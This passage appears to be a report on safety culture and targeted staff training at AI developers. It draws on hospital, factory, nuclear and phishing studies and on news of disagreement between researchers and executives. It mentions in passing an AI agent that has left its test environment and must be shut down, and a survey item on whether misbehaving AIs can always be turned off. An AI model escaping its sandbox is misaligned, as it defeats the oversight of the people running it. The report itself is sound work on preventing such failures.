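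Such a gap has at least three possible explanations. Managers may know about safety measures that staff haven't heard of. Managers may also hear less about problems, because people soften bad news when reporting to them. And when managers rate "management", they are partly rating themselves. An AI developer that finds the same gap could ask factual questions to distinguish between these explanations. If executives think two safety tests failed before launches last year and the records contain seven, bad news isn't reaching them.

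### Separating rank, profession and team

Rank, profession and team overlap, and the effect of one can depend on another. In the American hospitals, the gap between senior managers and the front line was wider among nurses than in other professions, and narrower among doctors. *Patient Safety Climate in 92 US Hospitals* (2009), a second analysis of the same survey, found the worst safety climate in emergency departments and the best in non-clinical areas. Nurses were generally more negative than doctors about their unit's support for safety, but on most other dimensions the difference between them depended on where they worked.

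Scores sometimes depend more on team than on profession. In *Patient safety in surgical environments*, a Norwegian study, anaesthetists and anaesthesia nurses both gave higher scores than surgeons and operating theatre nurses. Comparing all doctors with all nurses would have mixed these groups together. Ancillary staff, who had the least contact with patients, gave the lowest scores, whereas the American survey found a better climate outside clinical areas. Being further from the hazard therefore doesn't reliably make staff more optimistic.

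Comparing average safety culture scores between departments can mislead when the departments have different mixes of junior and senior staff. Suppose junior staff at an AI developer average 3 out of 5 and senior staff average 4, in every department. If 80% of safety researchers are junior, their overall average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. If only 30% of product engineers are junior, theirs is 3.7. Safety research scores lower overall, even though staff at the same level give the same average score in both departments. Changing how the company runs safety research would not address the difference, which comes from seniority.

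The remedy is to compare people who are alike in other respects, such as junior researchers with junior engineers. This needs enough people in every combination of function, rank and office, and it makes individuals easier to identify. Six functions, three ranks and four offices make 72 combinations, many of which would contain nobody or only one person.

### Researchers and executives at AI developers

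In November 2026, Axios reported something similar to the gap between ranks in hospitals. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew about internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) summarises the report as a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives.

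Both companies in effect disagreed. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company may hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security.

According to the sources, the researchers also disagree among themselves. Some think that people can solve the problem of controlling such models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. The executives have expressed similar fears in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for slower progress. Researchers and executives may therefore differ less in how dangerous they think the models are than in what they would give up because of that danger, and a survey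 would need questions about both.

A New York Times report from September, republished by The Irish Times, offers similar evidence. It relies on a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, six of whom said that staff were urging top executives to pause development. According to the report, employees of different companies were also talking in encrypted chats and at private dinners. If that is common, safety-minded researchers may form an occupational subculture across companies, and a researcher at OpenAI may have more in common with one at Anthropic than with OpenAI's sales staff.

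These reports make a gap between ranks plausible, but they are weak evidence of its size, partly because nobody asked the executives and the researchers the same question. The sources, like employees who resign and write essays, were not a random sample, and some may have spoken to both newsrooms. Two dozen sources are also few when Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees.

### Technical staff and everyone else at Anthropic

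Shortly after David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, commented that Anthropic works hard at its safety culture and that this shows especially among its technical staff. They seem to him to understand the problems better than their counterparts at other companies, though still not well enough. But conversations have convinced him that "much of Anthropic does not share that same safety culture". He says some people there expect to muddle through because they are better at running things than their competitors.

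Mowshowitz is describing subcultures, and he may be right, but his evidence is weaker than Axios's because he doesn't say how many people he talked to or which parts of the company the complacent ones came from. "Technical staff" is also a loose category. AI companies give the title "member of technical staff" to people with very different jobs, so the phrase could include both the researcher who designs a safety test and the engineer who wants to launch.

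Safety culture may vary more with length of service than with job function. In the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told her that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Newer staff may have joined for other reasons, such as the pay or the November stock market flotation. A survey could easily test this by asking people which year they joined, if the answers were grouped into bands broad enough to protect the anonymity of the few who remain from the first year.

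Anthropic's own account is closer to the integration view. The company told Mint that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". But this describes how it distributes safety work, and sales staff could have safety duties without thinking about danger as researchers do.

### Beliefs about risk by role

Field's survey is the only one of these sources in which people in different roles answered the same questions. It compares how AI safety researchers, academics and people in industry rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

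| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers and industry staff differed by two points on whether people overstate the catastrophic risks. This is a very large effect size, about 1.7 relative to the spread of all answers. But the groups hardly differed on the last statement, which is the closest to safety culture. Industry staff were, if anything, slightly less inclined than safety researchers to call safety work a waste of time.

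The numbers are too small to support much more than that. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Ten respondents were safety researchers and 18 worked in industry, but the decimals in the published averages suggest only about seven of the safety researchers and 14 of the industry staff answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge, so they may resemble each other more than safety researchers generally do. Field also doesn't identify the industry staff's employers, and few of these staff may work for a company that trains advanced models. The survey appeared in January 2025, and opinions have probably changed since the incidents of 2026.

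Field measured beliefs about risk, which are not the same as safety culture. A product engineer who thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown may still insist on repairing a broken test before a launch, while someone who expects a disaster may launch anyway because a competitor will if they don't. The survey shows that people in different roles may have very different ideas of the danger, so a developer can't assume that "safety comes first" means the same to all of them.

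### A comparison that developers could already make

No comparison of staff groups within one developer has been published, but the data may exist. A developer that surveys its staff privately and records each person's department and rank could calculate ICC(1) and r_wg for its safety questions in an afternoon. It could publish both numbers without revealing any team's score, because neither shows which groups scored high or low.

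If safety is the same priority across Anthropic, ICC(1) should be close to 0 and r_wg high. If Mowshowitz is right, ICC(1) should be well above 0, provided the analyst compares the groups that differ. Comparing only departments, for example, could miss a wide gap between people who joined in 2021 and those who joined last spring.

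## What training does each group need, and when is training the wrong remedy?

Each group needs training in the skills it lacks for dealing with the hazards in its own work. Product engineers may have to learn where to report a failed test, and executives may need practice in weighing a failed test against a launch date. Training is the wrong remedy for people who know what to do and how to do it, but who lack the time or authority, or expect to suffer for doing it. Any of these problems can produce the same low survey score, so a company should find the cause before it assigns training.

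### Organisation, task and person

The usual way to find out what training each group needs is a needs analysis, done before anyone designs the training. In 1961 the psychologists William McGehee and Paul Thayer divided it into analyses of the organisation, the task and the person.

At the company with the broken scoring script, the analysts would start by examining the organisation. They would look for launches that went ahead after a failed test, and ask whether anyone listens when a person reports a failure two days before a launch. They would then know where training might help and whether people could use it afterwards.

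Then they would break the task into steps. Somebody has to notice that the script counts crashed runs as refusals, work out how many results are wrong, tell a person who can stop the launch, and explain how sure she is. These steps need different abilities, so someone who is good at finding the fault may still struggle to explain it to a launch committee.

The last step is to assess individual people. The analysts could give ten engineers a script with the same fault and watch what each does. If nine find the fault but only two know whom to tell, a course on reading scripts would waste their time.

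### From a list of tasks to a course

The nuclear industry does this with what it calls the systematic approach to training, which spread after the Three Mile Island accident. Its five phases are analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation. Trainers list what a job requires, turn the abilities staff lack into objectives, write the lessons, teach them, and check whether people then do the job better.

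According to the IAEA's 2021 guide *Systematic Approach to Training for Nuclear Facility Personnel*, the analysis identifies the attitudes, management abilities and interpersonal skills a job needs, as well as the technical skills. It also often finds faults in a plant's procedures, equipment or organisation, which training would not fix. The IAEA says the approach has proved itself over decades. That may be right, but the agency has long promoted the method, and a good record in plants that use it doesn't show how they would have done without it.

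Analysing every job in full would take a great deal of work, so nuclear plants match the effort to the risk. The IAEA's *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of Systematic Approach* (2025) lists criteria such as a role's importance to safety, the size of the hazard and the complexity of the work. An AI developer could analyse in detail the jobs of people who can copy a model or approve a launch, and give other staff something shorter. The publication also warns that plants used the approach widely for reactor operators but less for other staff, and that people came to see it as a way to satisfy regulators.

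Information security has a similar method. In Merritt, Hansche and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out guidance for federal agencies, which other organisations may use. The analysis has five steps, and an AI developer could apply them to failed tests like this:

1. Identify what each role has to do. A product engineer has to recognise a safeguard that fails and report it.
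2. Identify the audience, which here is everyone who works on the launch, including contractors.
3. Match the needs to the audience. All of them need to know the reporting channel, but only some need to know how the scoring works.
4. Find out what people can already do, through interviews, exercises or records of past incidents.
5. Subtract what they can do from what they need to do. The course should cover the difference.

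Under this guidance, staff take role-based training in addition to the general course. A system administrator, for example, takes the annual training for all staff, then extra training with the IT department, and then training specific to her own responsibilities.

Merritt and colleagues also mention choosing which tasks to train by how difficult, important and frequent each one is. Reporting a failed test just before a launch is difficult and important but rare. People won't get good at it through daily work, so it is a better subject for a drill than a task they do every week.

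The table below applies this to the six staff groups of a typical AI developer. It is a first guess that a needs analysis should correct.

| Staff group | Something to practise | An obstacle that practice won't remove |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Telling people outside the team about an ability that nobody predicted | Promotions that go to whoever builds the strongest model |
| Safety research | Explaining an uncertain test result so that a launch committee can act on it | A committee that doesn't have to reply |
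| Product engineering | Recognising a safeguard that fails in real use, and reporting it | A schedule with no time for repairs |
| Infrastructure and security | Shutting down an AI agent that has left its test environment | No authority to interrupt somebody else's experiment |
| Policy and commercial staff | Checking a claim about safety against the test behind it | A bonus for a sale that nobody has assessed |
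| Executives | Deciding what to do about a failed test, in a rehearsal | Their own bonus, if it depends on the launch date |

### Four causes of a low score

A company needs a decision rule because of the entries in the right-hand column. Merritt and colleagues warn against using training for a problem that isn't a gap in knowledge or skill, and against repeating a course that has already failed. They think organisations often skip analysing their needs because they believe they already know them.

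When a group scores low, the company can ask what stops its members from acting.

| What is missing | How to check | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ask a factual question, such as who can stop a launch | Tell them, in a short course or on the launch checklist |
| Skill | Have them do the task in an exercise | Practice, with feedback |
| Time or authority | Look at schedules, and at who may overrule whom | Change the schedule or give them the power to act |
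| A good reason to act | Find out what happened to the last people who did | Change the rewards, protect those people, and act on what they report |

Training is the main remedy only when staff lack knowledge or skill. An exercise is a good way to distinguish these causes from others because it removes most of the pressure. If engineers promptly report a planted fault in an exercise but not a real one in the week of a launch, another exercise is unlikely to help.

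A group may not need a course even when it lacks knowledge. Staff forget an email address they heard in a training video months earlier. A contact button on the page where they read test results may help more than the video, and it takes none of their time.

### Same score, different remedies

Suppose product engineers and capability researchers at an AI developer both average 2.8 out of 5 on the survey item "People on my team raise concerns about a launch". The company can't tell why from the scores, so it interviews some people from each group and asks them to name the reporting channel.

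Only 30% of the engineers can name the channel, but 80% of those say they would use it, so 24% of all engineers (0.3 × 0.8) know the channel and would use it. Of the researchers, 90% can name it, but only 25% of those would use it, because the others expect the company to ignore them. That is about 23% of all researchers (0.9 × 0.25).

Now the company gives both groups the same course on the channel, and afterward everyone can name it. If each group's willingness to use the channel stays the same, the share who know it and would use it rises from 24% to 80% among the engineers, but only from 23% to 25% among the researchers.

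(The figure for engineers is probably too hopeful. The 30% who had already found the channel may be the ones who cared most about it, so the newly taught may be less willing to use it.)

Engineers need a short exercise using the real reporting channel when they join and again before a big launch, plus the button. The share of planted faults they report three months later and the time they take to report them are better measures of the training than a quiz at the end, which would test only short-term recall.

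The researchers' expectation may be wrong, so their case needs one more check. Suppose they raised 20 concerns last year. If the company changed something in response to 15 of them but never told anyone, the researchers lack information, and a monthly list of concerns and outcomes might be enough. If it changed something in only two cases and can't give good reasons for not acting on the rest, the researchers are right. A course on speaking up would then encourage them to take a risk that would probably achieve nothing, and might make them more cynical.

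In that case the company has to change what happens after a report. It could promise a written answer within three working days from someone with the power to delay the launch, and let the researcher appeal to the board if the answer makes no sense. The change is working if the answers arrive on time and an outsider who reads a random sample finds the reasons sound. The share of researchers who expect a fair hearing should rise later. If it rises before anything else has changed, the company has probably only promoted its process better, without improving it.

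### Feedback for supervisors

If staff expect their managers to ignore them, a company can try to change how the managers behave. Researchers have tested this more often than other ways of improving safety climate, though not very often. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) cites eight earlier experiments and similar studies, most of them aimed at changing how supervisors deal with their staff.

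Zohar (2002), in *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, gave line supervisors in one company weekly reports on how often safety came up when they talked with workers. To collect the data, interviewers asked workers at random times about their latest exchange with their supervisor. Section managers received the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety was a high priority.

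The share of exchanges that touched on safety rose from 9% to an average of 58%. In the 18 groups whose supervisors took part, minor injuries fell, while earplug use and safety climate scores rose. Nothing changed in the 18 control groups. The workers themselves had received no training, so they must have been responding to what their supervisors now seemed to want.

*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) describes three more companies that tried a similar method. This time senior managers also received summaries, with production figures to show that output hadn't suffered. In the refining section of an oil company's plant, the share of exchanges about safety rose from about 35% to 50% over three months of feedback, then to about 70% in the four months after the feedback ended. Zohar and Luria think it kept rising because managers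 had come to regard safety as part of a supervisor's job. But both sections of the plant received the feedback, so there was no control group to rule out other explanations.

The best design belongs to Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*. They worked in a factory that builds sections of large metal structures, with 364 workers in 26 teams, and assigned 13 supervisors at random to receive feedback. (One of the 13 was about to retire and refused, so another supervisor took his place.)

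Students phoned seven to nine workers in each team and asked how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to the supervisor in their last conversation. Each supervisor in the feedback group saw his team's averages as three bars on a graph, next to the average for the other supervisors in that group. He then chose the scores he wanted to reach by the next session, six weeks later. Each supervisor had only two sessions, of 30 to 45 minutes each. The graduate students who ran them had about an hour's training and gave no advice on how to improve.

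The researchers surveyed the workers six to eight weeks before and after the programme. Two outside safety consultants, who didn't know which group each team was in, inspected the work areas.

| Measure | Feedback teams | Control teams | Extra change with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Safety behaviour, by workers' own account (1 to 5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 | +0.21 |
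| Teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.92 to 3.44 | 2.67 to 2.71 | +0.48 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 | −0.29 |
| Inspectors' safety score (1 to 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 | +1.92 |

Safety climate improved by an effect size of about 0.7, which is large for a programme that took about an hour of each supervisor's time. It is also the least surprising result, because the climate questions were about the supervisor, whom the programme had just encouraged to talk about safety. The inspectors' scores are much better evidence. They suggest that the teams worked more safely and didn't just hear more about safety.

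There are reasons for caution. This was one factory and 26 supervisors. The researchers had planned to return after a year, but the company changed hands and they couldn't, so nobody knows whether the gains lasted. The supervisors in the feedback group also talked less about speed, and the study didn't measure output. One published figure looks wrong as well: the average for messages about teamwork starts at 0.77, on a scale whose lowest score is 1. (The paper also says that a search found no earlier experiments on improving safety climate, which overlooks Zohar's own from 2002.)

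An AI developer could copy the method with little effort. Once a month, an outside body could ask a few random members of each team how important the launch date and the test results had seemed in their last talk with the team lead. The lead would see only the averages. But even a lead who often talks about safety can't move a launch date that an executive has fixed. Zohar and Polachek say later programmes should include higher managers, and at an AI developer those managers may matter more than team leads.

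### Hospital programmes

Hospitals have tried many more culture programmes, including team training, safety rounds in which executives visit the wards, and packages of measures for single units. In 2013 Sallie Weaver and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of these programmes in *Promoting a Culture of Safety as a Patient Safety Strategy*. Of these, 29 studies found some improvement in culture or patients' outcomes, but the reviewers rated the evidence as weak because most studies compared the same hospital before and after the programme, without a control group.

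The factory trial shows how misleading that can be. Workers in the feedback teams rated their own safety behaviour 0.39 points higher afterwards, but those in the control teams also rated theirs 0.18 points higher, perhaps because the phone calls had made them think about safety. Without the control teams, the feedback would have seemed almost twice as effective as it was. A hospital that starts a programme after a bad year has a further problem, since the next year would probably be better even without the programme.

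So the 29 successes are encouraging, but they don't show how much a programme achieves. To find out, an AI developer should start its own programme in a random half of its teams and give it to the rest six months later.

### Permission to speak and power to stop

In July 2026, Kroll, Smart and colleagues objected in *Unsafe at any AUC* to the idea that a company can install a culture. (AUC is a measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories.) They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system. In their view, a culture grows out of a workplace's history and power relations, and its elements are "not deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects".

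Their main point is that even when a good culture allows a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, preventing an accident depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept the resulting delay or loss. If managers reopen that question under pressure each time, they can easily override the objection. Engineers were allowed to warn against launching the shuttle Challenger in the cold, and they did, but managers approved the launch.

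Training alone is not enough for appointed critics either. A company might train a safety researcher to play devil's advocate at every launch review. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which assigned dissent had little effect when others regarded it as part of the procedure. A critic also needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

This is a good argument against sending the researchers in the example on a course in speaking up. But "predictable" goes too far if it means nobody can forecast the effect of any cultural programme. In Zohar and Polachek's trial, blinded inspectors saw a difference after two short sessions. However, that factory's senior managers supported the programme and wanted to close the gap between their written policy and what happened on the shop floor, and the teams could control the hazards. The trial doesn't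 show that better conversations would stop a launch that the directors want.

Kroll and colleagues still accept that team training can improve safety substantially when it helps people get past rank and rigid roles, and when it gives them a shared understanding of the situation. They also recommend rehearsals such as the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. This lets people voice doubts that would otherwise sound disloyal. A month before a launch, while there is still time to make changes, an AI developer could hold a premortem with engineers, researchers and an executive.

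One model for giving staff the power to stop work is the error budget, which large technology companies already use to keep websites running. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When downtime exceeds that limit, the engineers can delay new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but doing so is meant to be burdensome, and somebody has to write up what happened.

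A developer could treat failed safety tests in the same way, with a limit that executives agree to before they know which launch it will delay. Staff would then need training in how the rule works, and that training would cover an actual commitment. But Kroll and colleagues acknowledge an important difference. A company loses money when its website is down, so it has its own reasons to keep the promise. They think that when safety conflicts with the company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for instance from regulation.

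### What the AI Act asks for

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has a requirement related to staff training. It originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, roughly the knowledge and skill to use AI sensibly and understand its risks.

The EU loosened its AI literacy requirement in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a regulation dated 8 July that amended the AI Act (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Since 27 July, companies have had to take measures that support AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. They no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

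The European Commission had proposed dropping the duty and merely having governments encourage literacy, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the result a binding "obligation of means", so a company must make an effort but needn't achieve a particular result. The two law firms disagree about how close the final text is to Parliament's version. Official guidance may make the duty more specific, since an AI Board is to develop recommendations and common objectives, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

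Article 4 might help the engineers in the example, because a session on the failures of AI systems could easily include how to report one. It does nothing for the researchers, whose AI literacy is already as high as anyone's. An AI developer could comply fully by teaching people things they already know, and the law doesn't require it to listen to its researchers.

It is hard to judge from developers' public statements what they teach their own staff about safety. The measures closest to training in the EU's Code of Practice, such as the yearly reminder of the whistleblower policy, are meant for all staff alike. When OpenAI's spokesman replied to David Robinson in October, the changes the spokesman listed included training for models but none for employees. That is weak evidence of what OpenAI does, since companies don't usually mention internal courses when replying to a critic.

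Readers would also learn little from the number of courses staff completed. A developer could instead publish which tasks each staff group practises, how many planted faults the group reported before and after training, and which low scores the developer decided not to address with training.

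## Does targeted training work better than the same course for everyone?

Targeted training probably works a little better than the same course for everyone, but the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from studies of health leaflets and websites adjusted to each reader, which found a small advantage. In a randomised trial with almost 20,000 hospital employees, a lesson about the fake email an employee had fallen for worked no better than general advice about phishing. None of the trials described below took place at an AI developer.

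### Four comparisons

People who recommend targeted training often cite studies that tested something else. For example, an AI developer that wants its product engineers to report failed safety tests could run four different trials.

| Comparison | What the developer would do | What a better result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Training against none | Half the engineers take a course and half don't | The course does some good |
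| Engaging against passive | Half rehearse a report and half watch a video about reporting | Practice works better than watching |
| Targeted against generic | Half take a course for product engineers and half take the company-wide one | Fitting the course to the group helps |
| Tailored against targeted | Half take the engineers' course and half take a version adjusted to each person's mistakes in an assessment | Fitting it to the individual helps further |

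Only the last two trials would help the company decide whether to fit training to people. New courses tend to differ from old ones in several ways at once. For example, a company that replaces a yearly video with a separate exercise for each of its six staff groups has changed both the content and the method. If engineers then report more faults, the company can't tell which change helped. One exercise for all staff might have produced the same improvement with a sixth of the design work.

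### Training against no training

Safety training changes what people do. In *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2012) found 22 randomised trials published between 1996 and 2007, on subjects from office ergonomics to farm accidents. They left out the weaker results and decided before seeing the final figures how large an effect had to be to count.

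| Outcome | Trials of fair or good quality | Median effect size (d) | Evidence that training works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 2.52 | Insufficient, because there are too few trials |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 1 | 0.84 | Insufficient, because there are too few trials |
| Behaviour | 6 | 1.09 | Strong |
| Injuries, illnesses and symptoms | 5 | −0.04 | Insufficient, because the effects are small and point both ways |

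An effect size of 1.09 means that the average trained worker behaves more safely than about 86% of untrained workers. Three of the six trials on behaviour relied on workers' reports of their own conduct. The other three measured behaviour by observation, and their effects still ranged from about 0.2 to 1.25.

The last row is more sobering because four of the five trials in it had also improved behaviour. The courses may have been too short, since about two thirds of the programmes in the review had only one session. The usual six-month follow-up may also be too short to show a fall in injuries. An AI developer should expect a similar delay. A course might raise the share of planted faults that staff report long before anyone can tell whether it prevents harm.

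A later meta-analysis, *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, drew on 157 studies and found an overall effect of 0.78. The effect was 0.92 for trainees' reactions to the course and 1.18 for learning. It also compared courses by their content, by whether they encouraged good outcomes or warned of bad ones, and by whether they protected employees or outsiders. The last distinction matters to AI developers, whose mistakes mostly hurt other people. But none of these comparisons shows whether a course for one staff group works better than a course for everyone.

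### Practice against lectures

In 2006 Michael Burke and colleagues combined 95 studies of safety training and sorted the courses by how much trainees took part. Lectures, videos and pamphlets were the least engaging, and hands-on practice was the most. According to *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, more engaging courses led to more knowledge and fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries, but the results for safe behaviour were mixed. Burke and colleagues estimated that the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging.

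Burke (2011) later described a larger analysis of 113 studies and 24,694 workers in 16 countries. Highly engaging training was considerably better than less engaging training for both knowledge and behaviour when the hazard was severe.

Robson and colleagues were less convinced, because Burke's team had compared average results for each type of course across different studies. The studies of hands-on courses may have involved different workers, hazards or outcome measures, any of which could produce a gap. Robson and colleagues instead used trials that randomly assigned workers to a more or a less engaging course. Only three trials of good enough quality measured behaviour, and the median difference was just 0.06.

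That doesn't rule out a benefit from practice. All three courses lasted a single session, two of them less than an hour, and the Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010), a summary of the same review, describes the evidence as insufficient. The one comparison on health, from a trial on skin disease among nursing students, favoured the more engaging course by 0.60. But students in that course had seven sessions over three years, while the others got an information sheet, so the extra time could explain the difference just as well as the method.

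Burke's results may be right, but they are no argument for targeting. A company could give all its staff the same hands-on exercise.

### Earplugs

Two of the trials in Robson and colleagues' review fitted safety training to individual workers. In the larger one, Sally Lusk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,219 workers at a car factory to one of three half-hour programmes on hearing protection. The first was a computer course adjusted to what each worker said about their habits. The second was a similar course that was identical for everyone, and the third was a video.

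This experiment is close to a direct test of tailoring, because the two computer courses differed only in that respect. Robson and colleagues' review gives no figure for the difference between them, because it compared courses by how engaging they were and rated these two as equal. It reports only small differences in behaviour between more and less engaging courses, including those on hearing protection. Unless the untailored course did worse than the video, tailoring probably added little.

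In the other trial, by OiSaeng Hong and colleagues, some of the 612 construction workers took a course based on their own hearing tests and beliefs, which included practice in using earplugs. The rest watched a commercial video and got their test results with standard advice. The tailored course lasted 43 minutes and the alternative lasted 33. Because the first group had more time and practice as well as personal advice, even a big difference in earplug use would have been hard to attribute to the tailoring.

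### Health messages for one reader

Researchers have tested tailoring far more often in public health. A tailored leaflet for a smoker might mention how many cigarettes she smokes, why she wants to stop and why her last attempt failed. In *Does tailoring matter?* (2007), Seth Noar and colleagues combined 57 studies of printed materials, with 58,454 participants. The average correlation between tailoring and healthier behaviour was 0.074, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations. With that difference, the average reader of a tailored leaflet would do better than about 56% of people in the comparison group.

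Some comparison groups received generic material and others received nothing, and this difference affected the results. The average therefore doesn't measure only how much tailoring adds to a generic message.

*A Meta-Analysis of Web-Delivered Tailored Health Behavior Change Interventions* (2013) compared tailored with untailored programmes in 40 studies with 20,180 participants and found a similar effect of about 0.14. Not all the studies were randomised.

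*The Efficacy of Tailored Interventions*, an older review of 20 studies, found that tailored messages worked better in half of the studies and had no clear advantage in the rest. Participants preferred the tailored messages in any case, and read and remembered more of them. A company that judges a targeted course by its feedback forms would therefore probably overrate it.

In the same review, tailoring helped more when people could compare their current behaviour with their past behaviour. An AI developer could offer this comparison without writing separate courses, by showing each team how many planted faults it reported this quarter and last quarter.

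We would expect a mixed record if the true effect is small and many trials are too small to detect it. *Quality assessment of message tailoring studies* describes a trial by Bryan Blissmer and Edward McAuley, who mailed materials to 196 employees once a month for four months. One group got exercise advice that matched how ready each person was to take it up. A second got advice deliberately meant for people at a different stage of readiness, a third got standard exercise advice, and a fourth got material on another subject. The groups' overall activity didn't differ significantly.

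With about 49 people in each group, though, the trial was likely to detect an effect only if it was about 0.57 or larger, nearly four times the average in Noar's review. Unlike many larger studies, it deliberately gave one group the wrong version. If mismatched advice worked as well as matched advice in a large trial, that would show that the matching added nothing.

It's hard to say whether the effect of targeting at an AI developer would be larger or smaller than 0.15. A course for a whole staff group fits each person less closely than an individual leaflet does, which suggests a smaller effect. But two smokers need to do much the same thing, while an employee who can copy a model has quite different duties from one who sells access to it. The advantage of targeting depends heavily on how badly the general course serves a group. A targeted course could do much better if the general one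 omits something the group needs, such as how to shut down an AI agent that has left its test environment.

### Leadership courses and needs analysis

*Leadership training design, delivery, and implementation* (Lacerenza and colleagues, 2017) combined 335 samples of people who had taken leadership courses. The average effects were 0.63 for how trainees reacted, 0.73 for what they learned, 0.82 for what they used at work and 0.72 for results. Comparisons between courses supported designing training after a needs analysis, as well as using feedback, practice, sessions spread over time and face-to-face teaching.

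This is often cited as evidence for fitting training to people, but it has the same weakness as Burke's comparison. The studies with and without a needs analysis took place in different organisations, and no one assigned the needs analysis at random. An organisation that studies its needs may also hire better trainers and give people time to practise.

A needs analysis doesn't have to lead to separate courses. An AI developer might find that all six staff groups don't know the same fact, such as who can stop a launch. It should then give everyone the same short lesson.

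### Five versions of a phishing lesson

Phishing is a good subject for testing training because companies can send everybody the same fake email and record who clicks, rather than relying on what people say about themselves. Avoiding phishing links is also closer to an AI developer's work than wearing earplugs is.

The most useful trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital organisation. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The organisation had randomly divided the staff into five groups. In the control group, people who clicked a link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, they saw a lesson, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise. The lesson gave either general advice or advice about the email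 the person had just fallen for.

The table gives each group's average failure rate across the ten emails, calculated from the rates Ho and colleagues publish for each email.

| Group | Average share who clicked |
|---|---|
| No lesson | 13.8% |
| General advice, page to read | 12.2% |
| General advice, interactive | 11.9% |
| Advice on that email, page to read | 12.0% |
| Advice on that email, interactive | 12.1% |

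The lessons reduced clicking by about 1.7 percentage points. Fitting them to the email made no difference, as the average click rate was 12.0% with both general and specific advice. With almost 8,000 employees on each side of that comparison, even a one-point gap would probably have shown up.

One explanation is that few people read the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. The specific advice raised completion of the interactive exercise from 16% to 24%, but lowered completion of the reading page from 33% to 24%.

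People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who received one and didn't finish it. Those who finished chose to do so, and may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that people who completed a reading page showed no such advantage. Their point is reasonable but not decisive, because answering every question takes more patience than scrolling to a button, and patient people may also be slower to click on links.

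The trial is therefore a good test of tailored lessons that people can close immediately, but not of an hour-long exercise with colleagues. The advice also depended on the email, not the employee's job, so a nurse and an accountant who fell for the same fake message about holidays saw the same lesson.

Making a general course compulsory doesn't seem to solve the problem either. All employees had to take a yearly security course, and those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it much earlier. The course dates weren't randomised, but they depended largely on when people had joined.

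Two years before the San Diego emails went out, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) reported a worse result for training. Daniele Lain and colleagues showed half of the employees in their trial a training page when they clicked on a fake email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Ho and colleagues report that the trial covered 14,000 employees over 15 months.

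Lain's team followed this with *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). According to Ho and colleagues' summary, training helped slightly this time, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again. The lesson's content may therefore matter less than the reminder that phishing exists, in which case writing six versions of the lesson would add little.

### Easier emails can look like progress

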